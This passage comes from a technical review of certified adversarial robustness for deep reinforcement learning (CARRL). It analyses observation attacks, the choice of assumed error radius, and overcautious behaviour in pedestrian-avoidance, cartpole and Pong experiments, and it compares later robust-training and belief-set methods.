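The second formula follows from differentiating the softmax. It means the attacker moves the pedestrian's reported position in whichever direction raises the worst action's value relative to a weighted average of all the values. Both coordinates normally move by the full attack radius, so the reported position lies at a corner of a square around the true one. With a radius of 0.23 m, the pedestrian appears 0.33 m from her true position.

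This invented example has three headings, and the Q-values change linearly with her position. Going straight is the worst action, and the attack moves her reported position 0.23 m further ahead and 0.23 m further left.

| Heading | Q-value in the true state | Change per metre ahead | Change per metre to the left | Q-value at the reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.60 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.49 |
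| Straight | −0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.59 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.57 |

The nominal policy now goes straight and loses 0.70. With an attack radius of 0.17 m, the apparent value of going straight would reach only 0.41, so the robot would bear right and lose 0.10.

The certified rule avoids the mistake even with an assumed radius of 0.10 m. The lower bound is 0.29 for going straight and 0.54 for bearing right, so the robot bears right. No guarantee covers this decision, because the pedestrian's true position lies outside the uncertainty set. The rule still works because the attack exploits an action whose value changes steeply with the pedestrian's position, and the rule subtracts most from such actions. An assumed radius of 0.01 m would have been enough in this example.

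### What the attack does not test

The attack targets the nominal policy. All five steps use the network's Q-values rather than the lower bounds CARRL uses to choose actions. An attacker who knew about the defence could run the same procedure on the lower bounds, since their closed form has a gradient almost everywhere. Neither paper reports such an attack. The certificate would hold against it if the assumed radius were large enough, but the measured collision rates might be worse.

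The attack is also fairly weak against the plain DQN. It takes a single step based on the slopes at the true position, which can change within a few centimetres in a ReLU network. Everett and colleagues mention projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps, as an alternative. The softmax adds another inaccuracy. Returns in this task lie between −0.25 and 1, so no action can have more than about 3.5 times the probability of another. The attacker therefore raises the worst action's value relative to roughly the average of all 11 actions, although he only needs it to exceed the value of the best one.

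The action with the lowest Q-value does not always cause a collision. If the pedestrian is far away, it may be the heading that points furthest from the goal, which only delays the robot a little. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, a paper on driving by Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), argues that safety risks are concentrated in a few critical moments and that an attacker should learn when to strike. The attack on CARRL's robot does not choose its moments and pushes the robot toward the lowest-valued action throughout the run.

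### Collisions and reward as the assumed radius grows

Without the defence, attacks and noise greatly increase collisions, and larger errors increase them more. Everett and colleagues find that collisions fall as the assumed radius grows, whatever the size of the attack or noise. The reward also rises up to a radius of about 0.1 m. The improvement is largest for the strongest perturbations, an attack of 0.23 m and uniform noise of up to 0.5 m. Both papers plot these results without tabulating the values.

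Lütjens and colleagues report that the defence reduces the reward only marginally when observations are accurate. They also repeat the run from the introduction, with noise of up to 0.4 m, using an assumed radius of 0.1 m. This time the robot passes the obstacle and reaches its goal.

The reward drops sharply beyond a radius of about 0.1 m according to the 2019 text, and about 0.2 m according to the 2021 text. The 2019 paper is inconsistent, because in the caption to its results the reward increases up to 0.2 m for several perturbations, such as an attack of 0.17 m and noise of 0.28 m. In all these accounts, the reward rises up to 0.1 m and falls beyond 0.2 m. Between those radii, the outcome probably depends on the size of the perturbation, since a robot facing a 0.17 m attack has more to gain from a larger radius than one with accurate measurements.

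The reward can fall even when the robot collides less often. Turning a collision into a success raises the reward by 1.25, but turning it into a run that times out raises it by only 0.25, and turning a success into a timeout lowers it by 1. These invented results for 100 runs give an example.

| | Goals reached | Collisions | Timeouts | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.63 |
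| Moderate radius | 88 | 8 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Large radius | 30 | 2 | 68 | 0.30 |

The third robot is the safest and the least useful. Whether it earns less reward on average than the undefended robot depends on the penalty for a collision. When a collision scores −0.25, turning one success into a timeout loses exactly as much reward as turning four collisions into timeouts gains. If a collision scored −10, the mean reward would be −2.3 for the undefended robot and 0.10 for the third robot. The radius that earns the most reward is therefore the best choice only if −0.25 is an acceptable penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

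### Why the robot runs away

Everett and colleagues plot the robot's path for increasing assumed radii, with accurate observations. As the radius grows, the robot leaves more room around the pedestrian, and at 2 m it heads away from her and never reaches its goal.

The formula for the lower bound suggests how this happens. The agent lowers each heading's value by the assumed radius times the sum of two slopes, which measure how strongly the relaxed Q-value depends on the two coordinates of the pedestrian's position. As the radius grows, this reduction can outweigh the reward for getting closer to the goal. The robot then prefers headings whose values depend little on the pedestrian's position, and those probably lead away from her. It makes the same choice at the next step, and it cannot wait for her to pass because it always moves at 1 m/s.

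Value error is the first of three possible explanations for why the bounds become so misleading. Both papers attribute this error to states far from the training data, but they describe different mechanisms. Lütjens and colleagues think the uncertainty set grows until it contains such states. This is plausible at 2 m but hard to believe at 0.1 m, because a pedestrian 10 cm from a familiar position is still close to the training data.

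Everett and colleagues argue instead that cautious actions carry the robot into unfamiliar states, though they say this only partly explains the drop. This explanation is better because it can apply at small radii. A robot that turns away a little too often ends up in places it rarely visited in training, since random left and right turns during exploration tend to cancel out. The network may never have learned that turning back from such a place is worthwhile.

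The second possible explanation for the drop is loose bounds, which they suggest for the run at 2 m. In the example they plot, the bounds are already looser, though still useful, at radii of 0.1 m and 0.2 m in the two coordinates. Small errors matter because neighbouring headings have similar values, and a detour of two steps lowers the value by only about 0.03. But replacing the greedy bounds with the full linear program barely changed the rewards, so the greedy step alone cannot explain the drop. The relaxation that both versions share might still contribute.

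The third is the freezing-robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites the original definition, in which a planner in a sufficiently complex environment classifies every path forward as unsafe and stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Lütjens and colleagues note that this could happen to CARRL even with a perfect value function, if every action might lead to a collision.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes two causes of freezing. The first is that the regions where people might be are so large that together they block every path. CARRL can create this problem if the designer chooses a large radius. The second is that the robot plans as if people will not cooperate, so it makes wide detours even when it can predict their movements perfectly. CARRL is less exposed to this because its network was trained partly with pedestrians who make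 way.

Geometry suggests that freezing matters at an error radius of 2 m but not at 0.2 m. Suppose both agents have a radius of 0.5 m, so they collide when their centres are less than 1 m apart. The robot's goal is 6 m away, and the pedestrian stands still halfway. With an assumed error radius of 2 m, she could already be touching the robot when it sets off. With 0.2 m, the robot never has to stay more than 1.28 m from her measured position, and the shortest safe path is only about 20 cm longer than with perfect information. A moving pedestrian makes the calculation harder, but in open space with one other person there should usually be a safe way round.

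The sharp drop near 0.2 m is therefore more likely to come from the network or the bounds than from a real lack of safe actions. Neither paper reports the two experiments that could separate these causes. In the first, the agent would evaluate the network on a fine grid over the uncertainty set and use the lowest value. This is feasible with only two uncertain coordinates, and it would nearly eliminate the looseness of the bounds. If the robot still ran away at 0.2 m, the bounds would not be the cause. The second experiment would set the radius to zero once the robot had run away. If the nominal policy then failed to turn back, the cause would be value error.

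### Why the best radius follows the attack more closely than the noise

Lütjens and colleagues found that the radius with the highest reward rises linearly with the size of the attack but shows no correlation with the size of the noise. The 2021 results show some correlation with noise, but it is weaker than the correlation with attack size. According to both papers, the difference arises because the attack always places the reading on the edge of the permitted region, while uniform noise places it anywhere inside.

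Attacks and random noise differ greatly in how often the uncertainty set contains the pedestrian's true position. Under an attack at a corner of the square, the set contains it either always or never. Under uniform noise of up to $\sigma$ in each coordinate, with a smaller assumed radius $\rho$, the set contains it with probability $(\rho/\sigma)^2$.

| Error in each coordinate | Assumed radius 0.10 m | Assumed radius 0.20 m |
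|---|---|---|
| Attack of 0.17 m | 0% | 100% |
| Attack of 0.23 m | 0% | 0% |
| Noise of up to 0.28 m | 13% | 51% |
| Noise of up to 0.40 m | 6% | 25% |
| Noise of up to 0.50 m | 4% | 16% |

The guarantee against an attack begins to apply at a particular radius, and a larger radius only adds caution. With noise, each increase in the radius covers some more readings, and there is no obvious radius to choose. Noise also changes from one step to the next, so the robot can often correct a mistake before it matters, while an attacker keeps pushing the robot towards a bad action.

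A flat reward curve also makes the best radius hard to find. If 85% of runs reach the goal and the rest end in a collision, the mean reward over 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.02. Using the same seeds for every radius reduces the error in comparisons, but radii with nearly equal rewards can still be ranked in the wrong order by chance.

The table also shows that most of the reported improvement came without a guarantee. Up to a radius of 0.1 m, the reward rose even under the 0.23 m attack, where the true position was always outside the uncertainty set. Under the strongest noise, the true position was outside the set in 96% of readings. Covering the 0.23 m attack requires a radius of at least 0.23 m, which is in the range where the 2021 paper reports a sharp fall in reward. So in this task, most of the evidence that CARRL prevents collisions comes from settings where its certificate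 does not apply, and it supports the rule more as a useful way to make the agent cautious than as a way to prove guarantees.

### Pedestrians who try to collide

Everett and colleagues also tested the robot with accurate measurements and a hostile pedestrian. A collaboration coefficient $\lambda$ sets her behaviour. At 0.5 she follows ORCA, and at 0 she walks straight to her goal. When $\lambda$ is negative, each second she heads for where the robot is about to be with probability $|\lambda|$, and otherwise continues towards her goal. At −1 she always tries to collide with the robot.

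More aggressive pedestrians caused more collisions, and a larger assumed radius reduced them. It also raised the reward, but by less than in the tests with false observations. As before, too large a radius lowered the reward. The best radius was above zero against every hostile pedestrian and tended to be larger against the more aggressive ones. The defence made little difference with a cooperative pedestrian.

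The method has no formal guarantee here. Its bounds limit how much the network's Q-values can vary with the pedestrian's position, but those Q-values predict what happens with pedestrians like the ones in training. If a pedestrian chases the robot instead, the predictions are wrong even when the pedestrian's position is known exactly. The assumed radius doesn't cover the pedestrian's movement either. A person walking at 1 m/s can be 1 m away from any predicted position after a second, which is ten times the radius at which the reward stopped rising reliably.

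The defence helps because a robot that allows for errors in the pedestrian's position keeps more distance, which makes it harder for her to reach it. Any other way of keeping more distance might do the same. The obvious comparison is a nominal policy that treats the pedestrian as larger than she is, but Everett and colleagues did not run one for whole episodes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the certified bounds contribute anything beyond the extra distance.

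### What a simulation with two agents cannot show

The most obvious omission from the simulations is a crowd. Each pedestrian adds two uncertain coordinates, so ten pedestrians would mean 20 uncertain inputs. The certified rule evaluates each action as if every pedestrian were in the worst position for that action at the same time. With more pedestrians, the bounds would probably become looser, and the regions where each person might be would start to fill the gaps between people.

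Robots are more likely to freeze in denser crowds, but caution can hurt performance well before they freeze. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites one study in which robots froze only at 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which performance was three times worse somewhere between 0.2 and 0.55. A single pedestrian in a 10 m square is a density of 0.01. Other work shares CARRL's gap in testing. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities or tests at densities beyond those used in development.

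The simulated sensor is also simpler than a real one, since it makes errors in position but reports velocity exactly. Many robots estimate a pedestrian's velocity from successive positions, so position errors cause velocity errors. If two readings 0.1 s apart are each wrong by up to 0.1 m, a simple estimate of speed along one axis can be wrong by up to 2 m/s. Filtering would reduce this, but the remaining velocity error would still need its own radius, which the experiments set to zero. The simulator also has no missed detections, delays or confusion between two people, and a box around the measured position doesn't represent these errors.

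Finally, the simulated robot cannot brake. A real robot usually can, and stopping is often sensible when every heading looks dangerous. Adding a stop action might prevent some collisions that are now unavoidable, but it might also lead the robot to stand still where it now runs away, which scores just as badly when time runs out.

### Evidence from physical robots and vehicles

A limited search of the research literature, including work on driving and drones, found no published trial of CARRL on a physical machine. The search did not cover news reports or include specific queries about ships or crewed aircraft, so it could have missed an application there.

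The developers' own publications also suggest that the method was tested only in simulation. Lütjens and colleagues listed experiments on robotic hardware as future work in 2019, and the 2021 paper added only more simulations. The project page by Everett and Lütjens, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL*, describes the pedestrian and cartpole tests and lists the software as "under release review". Both also included the method in their MIT theses. The abstract of Lütjens's *Safe and robust reinforcement learning with neural network policies* (2019) reports fewer collisions under sensor noise in a pedestrian scenario, and the abstract of Everett's *Algorithms for robust autonomous navigation in human environments* (2020) lists the certified method among its contributions. Neither abstract mentions testing the method on hardware.

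Wei and colleagues use the name CARRL for a different method, "criticality-aware robust RL", which trains a driving policy against an attacker that learns to strike at critical moments. They report a collision rate of 3.67% in their default setting, 46.1% lower than the baselines. Their method does not choose actions by certified lower bounds, so its results are not evidence of how well the method of Lütjens and colleagues works.

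Work on drones has addressed the same problem in other ways. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate the drone's physical state from its recent sensor history, so the controller does not have to rely on raw, possibly manipulated readings. *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* (2023) describes a policy trained in simulation and transferred unchanged to a real drone. In its tests, smoothing successive readings with a low-pass or Kalman filter improved performance when the noise averaged zero.

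Such a filter would be a natural alternative to CARRL, which uses only the current reading, but neither CARRL paper compares the two. A filter can reduce the error from independent noise before the agent chooses an action, so the designer could assume a smaller radius. It would help much less against an attacker who pushes every reading in the same direction.

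## Cartpole and Pong

The developers also tested their method on two standard benchmarks. In cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and errors affect all of its inputs. In the video game Pong, the input is an image, and the agent computes the exact minimum instead of a lower bound.

### Balancing a pole

At each step of cartpole, the agent pushes the cart left or right. It observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A run ends when the pole leans more than 12° (0.2095 radians) or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Cart Pole*. The agent earns 1 per step, up to 200.

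Everett and colleagues trained a DQN with two hidden layers of four units on accurate observations, then tested it from starting conditions set by 200 random seeds. Lütjens and colleagues had earlier used a network of the same size. The last column of the table is derived from the radii, assuming independent noise in each variable.

| Paper | Error in each variable | Nominal reward | Assumed radius | Reward with the certified rule | Readings whose set contains the true state |
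|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Attack of 0.075 | 105 | 0.1 | 200 | 100% |
| 2021 | Noise of up to 0.5 | 145 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | Noise of up to 0.25 | 141 | 0.05 | 180 | 0.16% |

Without errors, the nominal policy scored 200 in the 2021 test and 199 in the 2019 test. The gradient-sign attack did more harm than noise over six times its size. When there are only two actions, this attack directly reduces the difference between their values. If no hidden unit switches on or off within the attack radius, the difference is linear, and no other error of the same size reduces it more.

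The recovery from 105 to 200 is the clearest case in either paper of a large gain at a radius where the guarantee applies. Most of the gains in the pedestrian task came at radii too small to cover the error. So did the 2019 cartpole gain, where the defence regained 39 of the 58 points lost to noise although the true state was almost always outside the uncertainty set.

Because the score is capped at 200 steps, an agent that would drop the pole just after step 200 scores the same as one that could balance it indefinitely. With the 0.02 s time step in the cartpole code of MTEnv, a software library, 200 steps last four seconds.

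The nominal policy also tolerated more noise in the 2021 paper than in the 2019 one, probably because the networks differed. Noise of up to 0.25 reduced the reward to 141 in 2019, while noise of up to 0.5 reduced it only to 145 in 2021.

### Why the rule helps in cartpole

Everett and colleagues attribute the recovery to planning for the worst state in the set, such as the one in which the pole is closest to falling. This cannot be the whole explanation. In a simplified cartpole where only the angle matters and left and right are mirror images, the correct action is to push in the direction the pole leans. Suppose also that the value of pushing right is highest at some rightward lean and decreases as the angle moves away from it in either direction.

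If the reading shows the pole leaning right, the uncertainty set extends further to the right of vertical than to the left. Pushing left at the right-hand end of the set has a lower value than pushing right anywhere in the set, so the worst-case rule pushes right, as the nominal policy does. The same argument applies to a leftward lean, so the two rules agree at every radius. An attack that made a rightward lean look like a leftward one would make both rules push the wrong way.

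The measured gain must therefore come from something the simplified version leaves out. The four variables may interact in a way that makes caution useful, or the network's values may not be mirror images. Loose bounds could also change which action is chosen. If the gain came mainly from asymmetries that arose in training, another network might benefit much less.

At large radii, the reward fell steeply for every size of attack and noise. Everett and colleagues say that the agent then considers too many states. At an assumed radius above 0.2095, even an upright reading could come from a pole that has already fallen to either side, so both actions have a very poor worst case.

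Loose bounds may contribute to the fall. The network has only eight hidden units, so one could find the exact minimum by solving a small linear program for each of the at most 256 combinations of on and off units. As in the pedestrian task, neither paper reports a test with exact minima.

### One radius for four different quantities

Everett and colleagues used the same radius for all four variables, although the method allows a different radius for each. The table shows what a radius of 0.1 means. The effects of a push follow from the masses, force and time step in MTEnv's code, assuming the cart is at rest and the pole is upright.

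| Variable | Radius of 0.1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.1 m | 4% of the distance from the centre to the limit |
| Cart velocity | 0.1 m/s | About half the effect of one push |
| Pole angle | 5.7° | 48% of the angle that ends the run |
| Pole's angular velocity | 0.1 rad/s | About a third of the effect of one push |

An error of 0.1 is minor for the cart's position but very large for the pole's angle. With noise of up to 0.5, more than most real angle sensors produce, an upright pole appears to lean more than 12° in 58% of readings.

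Real errors would probably have a different pattern. If a sensor measures the angle to within 0.001 radians and the agent estimates angular velocity from two readings 0.02 s apart, a suitable radius for angular velocity would be 0.1 rad/s, a hundred times the radius for the angle.

Using the same radius for every variable can make the agent cautious about the wrong one. Suppose an action's relaxed Q-value changes by 20 per radian of angle and by 5 per rad/s of angular velocity. With a radius of 0.1 for both, the agent subtracts 2.5 from the action's value, of which 2.0 comes from the angle. Reducing the angle's radius to 0.001 would lower the total to 0.52.

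The experiment is still a fair test of the rule, because the simulated errors were also the same size in all four variables. But it does not test separate radii, which both papers list as a contribution, and no other reported run used different non-zero radii for quantities with different units.

### Moving the ball in Pong

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up or down to return a ball to a computer-controlled opponent. The game ends when one player has 21 points, and the agent's reward is its score minus the opponent's, so losing 21–6 gives −15.

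The DQN receives the last four frames as greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in all. It has three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and two fully connected layers. It can choose from six actions, but Everett and colleagues note that four have no effect.

In the original frames, which are 210 pixels high and 160 wide, the attacker finds the ball by its brightness and moves it down by the attack radius, up to 7 pixels, but keeps it inside the playing area. An undefended agent then positions its paddle too low and misses the ball.

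The defender knows that the attacker moves the ball downwards. With an assumed radius of $\rho$ pixels, the agent does the following:

1. Make $\rho+1$ copies of the observation, with the ball raised by 0, 1, …, $\rho$ pixels.
2. Shrink each copy to the network's input size.
3. Run the DQN on all the copies in parallel.
4. Take the action whose lowest Q-value across the copies is highest.

The ball can move only by whole pixels, so the list is complete and the minimum is exact. A radius of 7 requires only eight passes through the network. The agent therefore applies the worst-case rule exactly, without a relaxation.

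Everett and colleagues ran 50 games with each combination of attack radius and assumed radius they tested. The nominal reward fell as the attack radius grew from 0 to 7 pixels. For a given attack radius, the reward generally rose with the assumed radius, peaked when the two were about equal, and then fell.

They suggest that a robust agent should place its paddle in the middle of the ball's possible positions so that it at least hits the ball, but this does not explain where the peak lies. Suppose the attack moves the ball down by 7 pixels. With an assumed radius of 7, the middle of the possible positions is 3.5 pixels below the true ball. With a radius of 14, it is exactly at the ball. An agent that centred its paddle should therefore do at least as well at 14 as at 7, yet the measured reward had already begun to fall by 14. The agent probably does not centre its paddle, which is plausible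 because it chooses actions by comparing their worst-case values.

### What the Pong test leaves open

The test shows that the worst-case rule can work with a convolutional network and a large input, but not that the certified rule would, because the agent never has to bound the network's output over a set of images.

The defender also knows that the attack moves only the ball, and in which direction. If the attacker moved the ball up instead, the agent would search on the wrong side of the observed position. With both radii at 7 pixels, the midpoint of the positions the agent considers would be 10.5 pixels from the true ball, further away than the observed position itself.

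This attack always moves the ball by the full radius, except near the edge, so an agent that also knew the attack's size could usually undo it easily. The worst-case rule is more useful when the displacement varies, but Everett and colleagues did not test this case.

Listing every possible image works only when there are few of them. If the ball could move up to 7 pixels vertically and up to 7 horizontally, in either direction, there would be $15^2=225$ images. If it could move down by 0 to 7 pixels independently in each of the four frames, there would be $8^4=4{,}096$.

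Many tests on Atari games, such as those by Zhang and colleagues, instead let any pixel change slightly. Even if each pixel could only stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there would be $3^{28{,}224}$, or about $10^{13{,}466}$, possible inputs. An agent cannot check them all, so it needs bounds or some other method. The Pong result does not show how well CARRL's bounds would work against such an attack.

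### Uncertainty sets based on physical changes

Pong nevertheless illustrates a better way to describe uncertainty about images, which is to list the positions the ball could be in. Moving the ball changes a few pixels by a large amount. A box that allowed every pixel to change that much would also contain images with the paddles erased. The list excludes these images because only the ball's position varies.

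Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) had already used the same idea in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* to check image classifiers and driving networks. Their tool, VeriVis, lists every distinct image that a change such as rotation or brightening can produce. There are infinitely many possible rotation angles, but many give the same image because pixels have whole-number coordinates and brightness levels.

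For a 299 × 299 pixel image and rotations of up to two degrees either way, VeriVis needs to check at most 95,496 angles. It uses only the network's outputs, so the network can be a black box. Checking every angle is practical for offline testing, but would take about a minute and a half at 1 ms per image. In Pong, the ball can move in only one direction, so there are only eight images, few enough to check during a single decision.

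When the possible changes are continuous, an agent can use bounds instead of a list. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so a box wide enough to cover the change would be too loose to be useful. Instead, they describe how each object in the scene moves, bound its pixels separately and reassemble the image.

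Estornell and colleagues bound the states that a system could reach when its controller acts on images. They tested their method on images of cartpole, a pendulum and Acrobot. Acrobot is a two-link arm whose first link rotates about a fixed point and whose second rotates about the end of the first, so two angles determine the whole image, however many pixels it has. For each pixel, the method finds two linear functions of the physical variables that enclose the pixel's value. It then carries these bounds through the controller and the system's dynamics to enclose all the reachable states.

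Their method checks a finished controller and does not choose actions. CARRL could use the same pixel bounds to choose actions, though neither CARRL paper tries this. The agent could replace each pixel with its lower or upper linear bound, as it already does for undecided units, and minimise the resulting linear function over the ranges of a few physical variables. The result would still be a valid bound, though possibly a loose one.

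Another option is to estimate the physical state from the image first. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) describes how to compute certified estimates of a camera's position and orientation. Such an estimate could serve as the uncertainty set for a network that takes the physical state as input. For agents that act directly on images, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) proposes a method for training them to withstand small pixel changes and suggests extending it to rotations and changes in colour or brightness.

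### Gain, peak and decline

In cartpole and Pong, as in the pedestrian task, the reward under attack rises with the assumed radius, then peaks and falls. In both benchmarks, the best radius under attack is close to the attack radius. Under uniform noise in cartpole, the best radius is smaller than the noise limit.

The researchers found these peaks by trying many radii against attacks of known size. A designer who does not know the attack size has to choose a radius in advance and may do worse. The choice matters most in tasks like cartpole, where the reward falls steeply at radii beyond the peak.

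In the other tasks, the decline in reward could come partly from the relaxation, which loosens as the radius grows. In Pong the minimum is exact and the reward still falls, so better bounds alone may not prevent the decline.

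## Why the rule is overcautious and how later methods reduce it

An agent may give up too much reward to stay safe for any of five reasons. The worst-case criterion may itself be too strict, the bounds may be loose, or the assumed radius may be larger than the real errors. The network's values may also be wrong far from the training data, or the agent may be guarding against states that its earlier readings rule out. The remedies differ because tighter bounds do not correct a radius that is too large, and a smaller radius does not repair a bad value function.

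### Telling the causes apart

The worst-case criterion can make the agent overcautious only where the best action changes within the uncertainty set. If one action has the highest Q-value at every state in the set, it also has the highest minimum, so the exact worst-case rule takes the same action as the nominal policy. Where the best action changes, a designer can test whether the criterion is too strict by replacing the minimum with an average over the same states and changing nothing else. If the agent then reaches its goal more often without more collisions, the criterion was too strict for the errors the agent faced.

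Li, Zhang and colleagues claim that such changes are rare because they estimate that the states near one fill a volume of about $\epsilon^d$, where $\epsilon$ is the radius and $d$ the number of inputs. This estimate fits ties between actions at isolated points. But if left is best in one region and right in the next, and the values vary continuously, the ties form a boundary between the regions, and the volume near it is proportional to $\epsilon$. For a pedestrian's position in the plane, a radius of 0.2 m puts a strip 0.4 m wide around each boundary, and a robot with 11 headings may have many boundaries.

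If the certified rule rejects an action that is best at every point of a fine grid over the set, loose bounds are almost certainly the cause. CROWN or a finer division of the set might then correct the choice.

To find out whether the radius is too large, the designer needs a record of the actual errors, which a simulator can supply. The radius is too large if the errors stay well below it and a smaller radius that still covers them earns more reward.

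The designer can detect inaccurate values by comparing the network's value with simulated returns at the state that produced an action's minimum. If the returns are well above that value, the agent is avoiding a danger that exists only in the network's estimate. The designer can also check whether the agent could have reached that state from any state that was possible one step earlier. If not, its past readings already rule the state out, and the rule is overcautious because it ignores them.

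These causes often act together, so the tests are informative only if the designer changes one thing at a time.

### Using the worst-case rule in training

CARRL applies its rule to a network that learned its values from accurate observations and without the rule. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) object that lower bounds computed one step at a time ignore the vulnerable states an attack may lead to. Their method, WocaR-RL, trains a second value function to estimate the return under the strongest attack. Its target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the worst action an attacker could induce in the next state. A relaxation of the network supplies the list of actions the attacker could induce. If the relaxation is loose, the list includes actions the attacker could not induce, which makes the value too low.

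Sun and Zheng put the worst-case rule itself into training. They treat the problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker, who knows that policy, responds. From the current Q-values, the agent's policy $\pi$ and the attacker's response $\omega$ are

$$\pi(o)=\arg\max_a\min_{\bar s\in B_\epsilon(o)}Q(\bar s,a),\qquad \omega(s)=\arg\min_{o\in B_\epsilon(s)}Q(s,\pi(o)),$$

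where $B_\epsilon$ contains everything within the radius $\epsilon$. The attacker looks for the reading that leads the agent to the action with the lowest value in the true state. The agent then learns from the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\,Q\bigl(s',\pi(\omega(s'))\bigr)-Q(s,a)\bigr],$$

with $\alpha$ here the learning rate. An ordinary DQN would use the best action in the next state $s'$. This agent uses the action it would actually take there after the attacker has falsified the reading, so its values include the effect of later attacks. Training needs access to the true states, which a simulator can provide.

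The attacker can also exploit the agent's caution, because the worst state the agent considers can be two radii from the true one. If a pedestrian is 1.3 m ahead and the radius is 0.3 m, the attacker can report her at 1.0 m and make the agent plan for 0.7 m. The agent may then reject a safe action and lose time, even if it never collides.

### A bound on the loss, and possible failure to converge

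Sun and Zheng bound the cost of this pessimism for an idealised version of the algorithm, which knows the environment's probabilities and updates every state and action in each round. Let $Q^{n}$ be the value of round $n$'s policy under attack. In the long run, the largest gap between $Q^{n}$ and $Q^*$ is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=2\epsilon\gamma\left(l_r+l_p\,|S|\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

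Here $l_r$ and $l_p$ limit how fast the reward and the transition probabilities can change with distance between states, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The proof also requires $R_{\max}$ to limit the size of negative rewards. The factor $2\epsilon$ comes from the two radii. The theorem concerns the attacker's response to the current values, but the same argument covers any fixed attack policy within the radius.

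The bound shrinks to zero with the radius, but it is very loose. With $\gamma=0.97$, the fraction in front of $\Delta$ is about 2,190. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no loss can exceed about $33R_{\max}$. Even with $l_p=0$, the bound is no tighter than this limit once the reward can change by 0.8% of $R_{\max}$ over one radius. The term with $|S|$ loosens the bound further and is infinite for continuous states, so the theorem does not cover the continuous gridworld in the paper's own experiments.

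The values may never settle, which is a problem for any claim about what happens "in the long run". The usual convergence argument requires updates to bring any two value functions closer together, but this can fail here because the policies change with the values. Sun and Zheng give an example with three states, three actions and two value functions that differ by at most 10. The worst-case rule picks different actions under the two functions, and after one update they differ by at least $11\gamma$, which is more than 10 if $\gamma$ exceeds 10/11.

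This shows that the usual proof of convergence fails, but not that the algorithm fails to converge. In that example, every action leads to the same state and the uncertainty set always contains all the states, so after one update all Q-values contain the same future term, the ranking of the actions stays fixed, and the values converge.

### Using past readings to shrink the set

An agent can also keep the worst-case criterion and reduce the number of states to which it applies. Sun and Zheng let the agent carry a set of possible states, $M_t$, from one step to the next. After action $a_t$ and the new reading $o_{t+1}$, the agent updates it in two steps:

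$$M'_t=\{s':\ P(s'\mid s,a_t)>0\ \text{for some } s\in M_t\},\qquad M_{t+1}=M'_t\cap B_\epsilon(o_{t+1}).$$

It finds every state it could have reached, then keeps those that the new reading allows.

Suppose the agent moves along a line and its last set of possible positions was [0, 2]. It moves forward by exactly 1, so it must now be in [1, 3]. The new reading is 3.5 with a radius of 1, which gives [2.5, 4.5]. The agent must be in both intervals, so it is in [2.5, 3]. If a drop begins at 4, an agent that uses only the latest reading must act as if it may already have gone over. An agent that also remembers the previous set can rule out any position beyond 3, so the drop is at least 1 away.

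The set always contains the true state as long as it did at the start, every error is within the radius, and the motion model includes every possible next state. If one of these conditions fails, the agent may be able to detect it. For example, a reading of 5.5 would allow [4.5, 6.5], which doesn't overlap [1, 3]. The set would then be empty, showing that some assumption was wrong.

The set shrank in this example because the change in the readings did not match the agent's movement. If [0, 2] came from a reading of 1, the reading rose by 2.5 while the agent moved by 1. An attacker who kept the error constant would have reported 2, which allows [1, 3] and removes nothing from the set. Like a filter, memory therefore helps more against noise that varies from step to step than against a constant error. Sun and Zheng leave open how an attacker might best manipulate the set.

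Uncertain motion also limits the gain. A pedestrian who can walk at 1 m/s in any direction may move 0.1 m between readings 0.1 s apart, so the old set grows only slightly before the agent intersects it with the new one. If the readings are 1 s apart, the old set grows by 1 m in every direction, and at an assumed radius of 0.2 m the old readings add almost no information.

CARRL could use this update without retraining, though neither CARRL paper tries it. The interval [2.5, 3] is a smaller uncertainty set with centre 2.75 and radius 0.25. In several dimensions, the overlap of two boxes is also a box, so the formula for the lower bound still applies if the agent also encloses the possible motion in a box.

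The update needs only a list of what is possible, not probabilities. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses the same operation, named belief support, for agents that cannot observe the full state.

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why memory helps. Two states reward opposite actions, and the attacker can make either look like the other. A third state, which the attacker cannot disguise, always leads to the first. An agent that remembers just having seen the third state can therefore identify the first, whereas an agent without memory cannot distinguish the first two. A strategic attacker would respond by changing which states to misreport.

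Zhang and colleagues had shown that there may be no policy without memory that is best from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that the same is true of policies that can use the whole history. If the probabilities of the starting states are known, a best policy exists, and they give an algorithm that approximates it. The algorithm splits each step into two moves, one in which the attacker picks the reading and one in which the agent picks the action. They ran it on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead.

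### Particles and purified images

The exact update is impractical when states are continuous and have many dimensions. Sun and Zheng replace it with two approximations.

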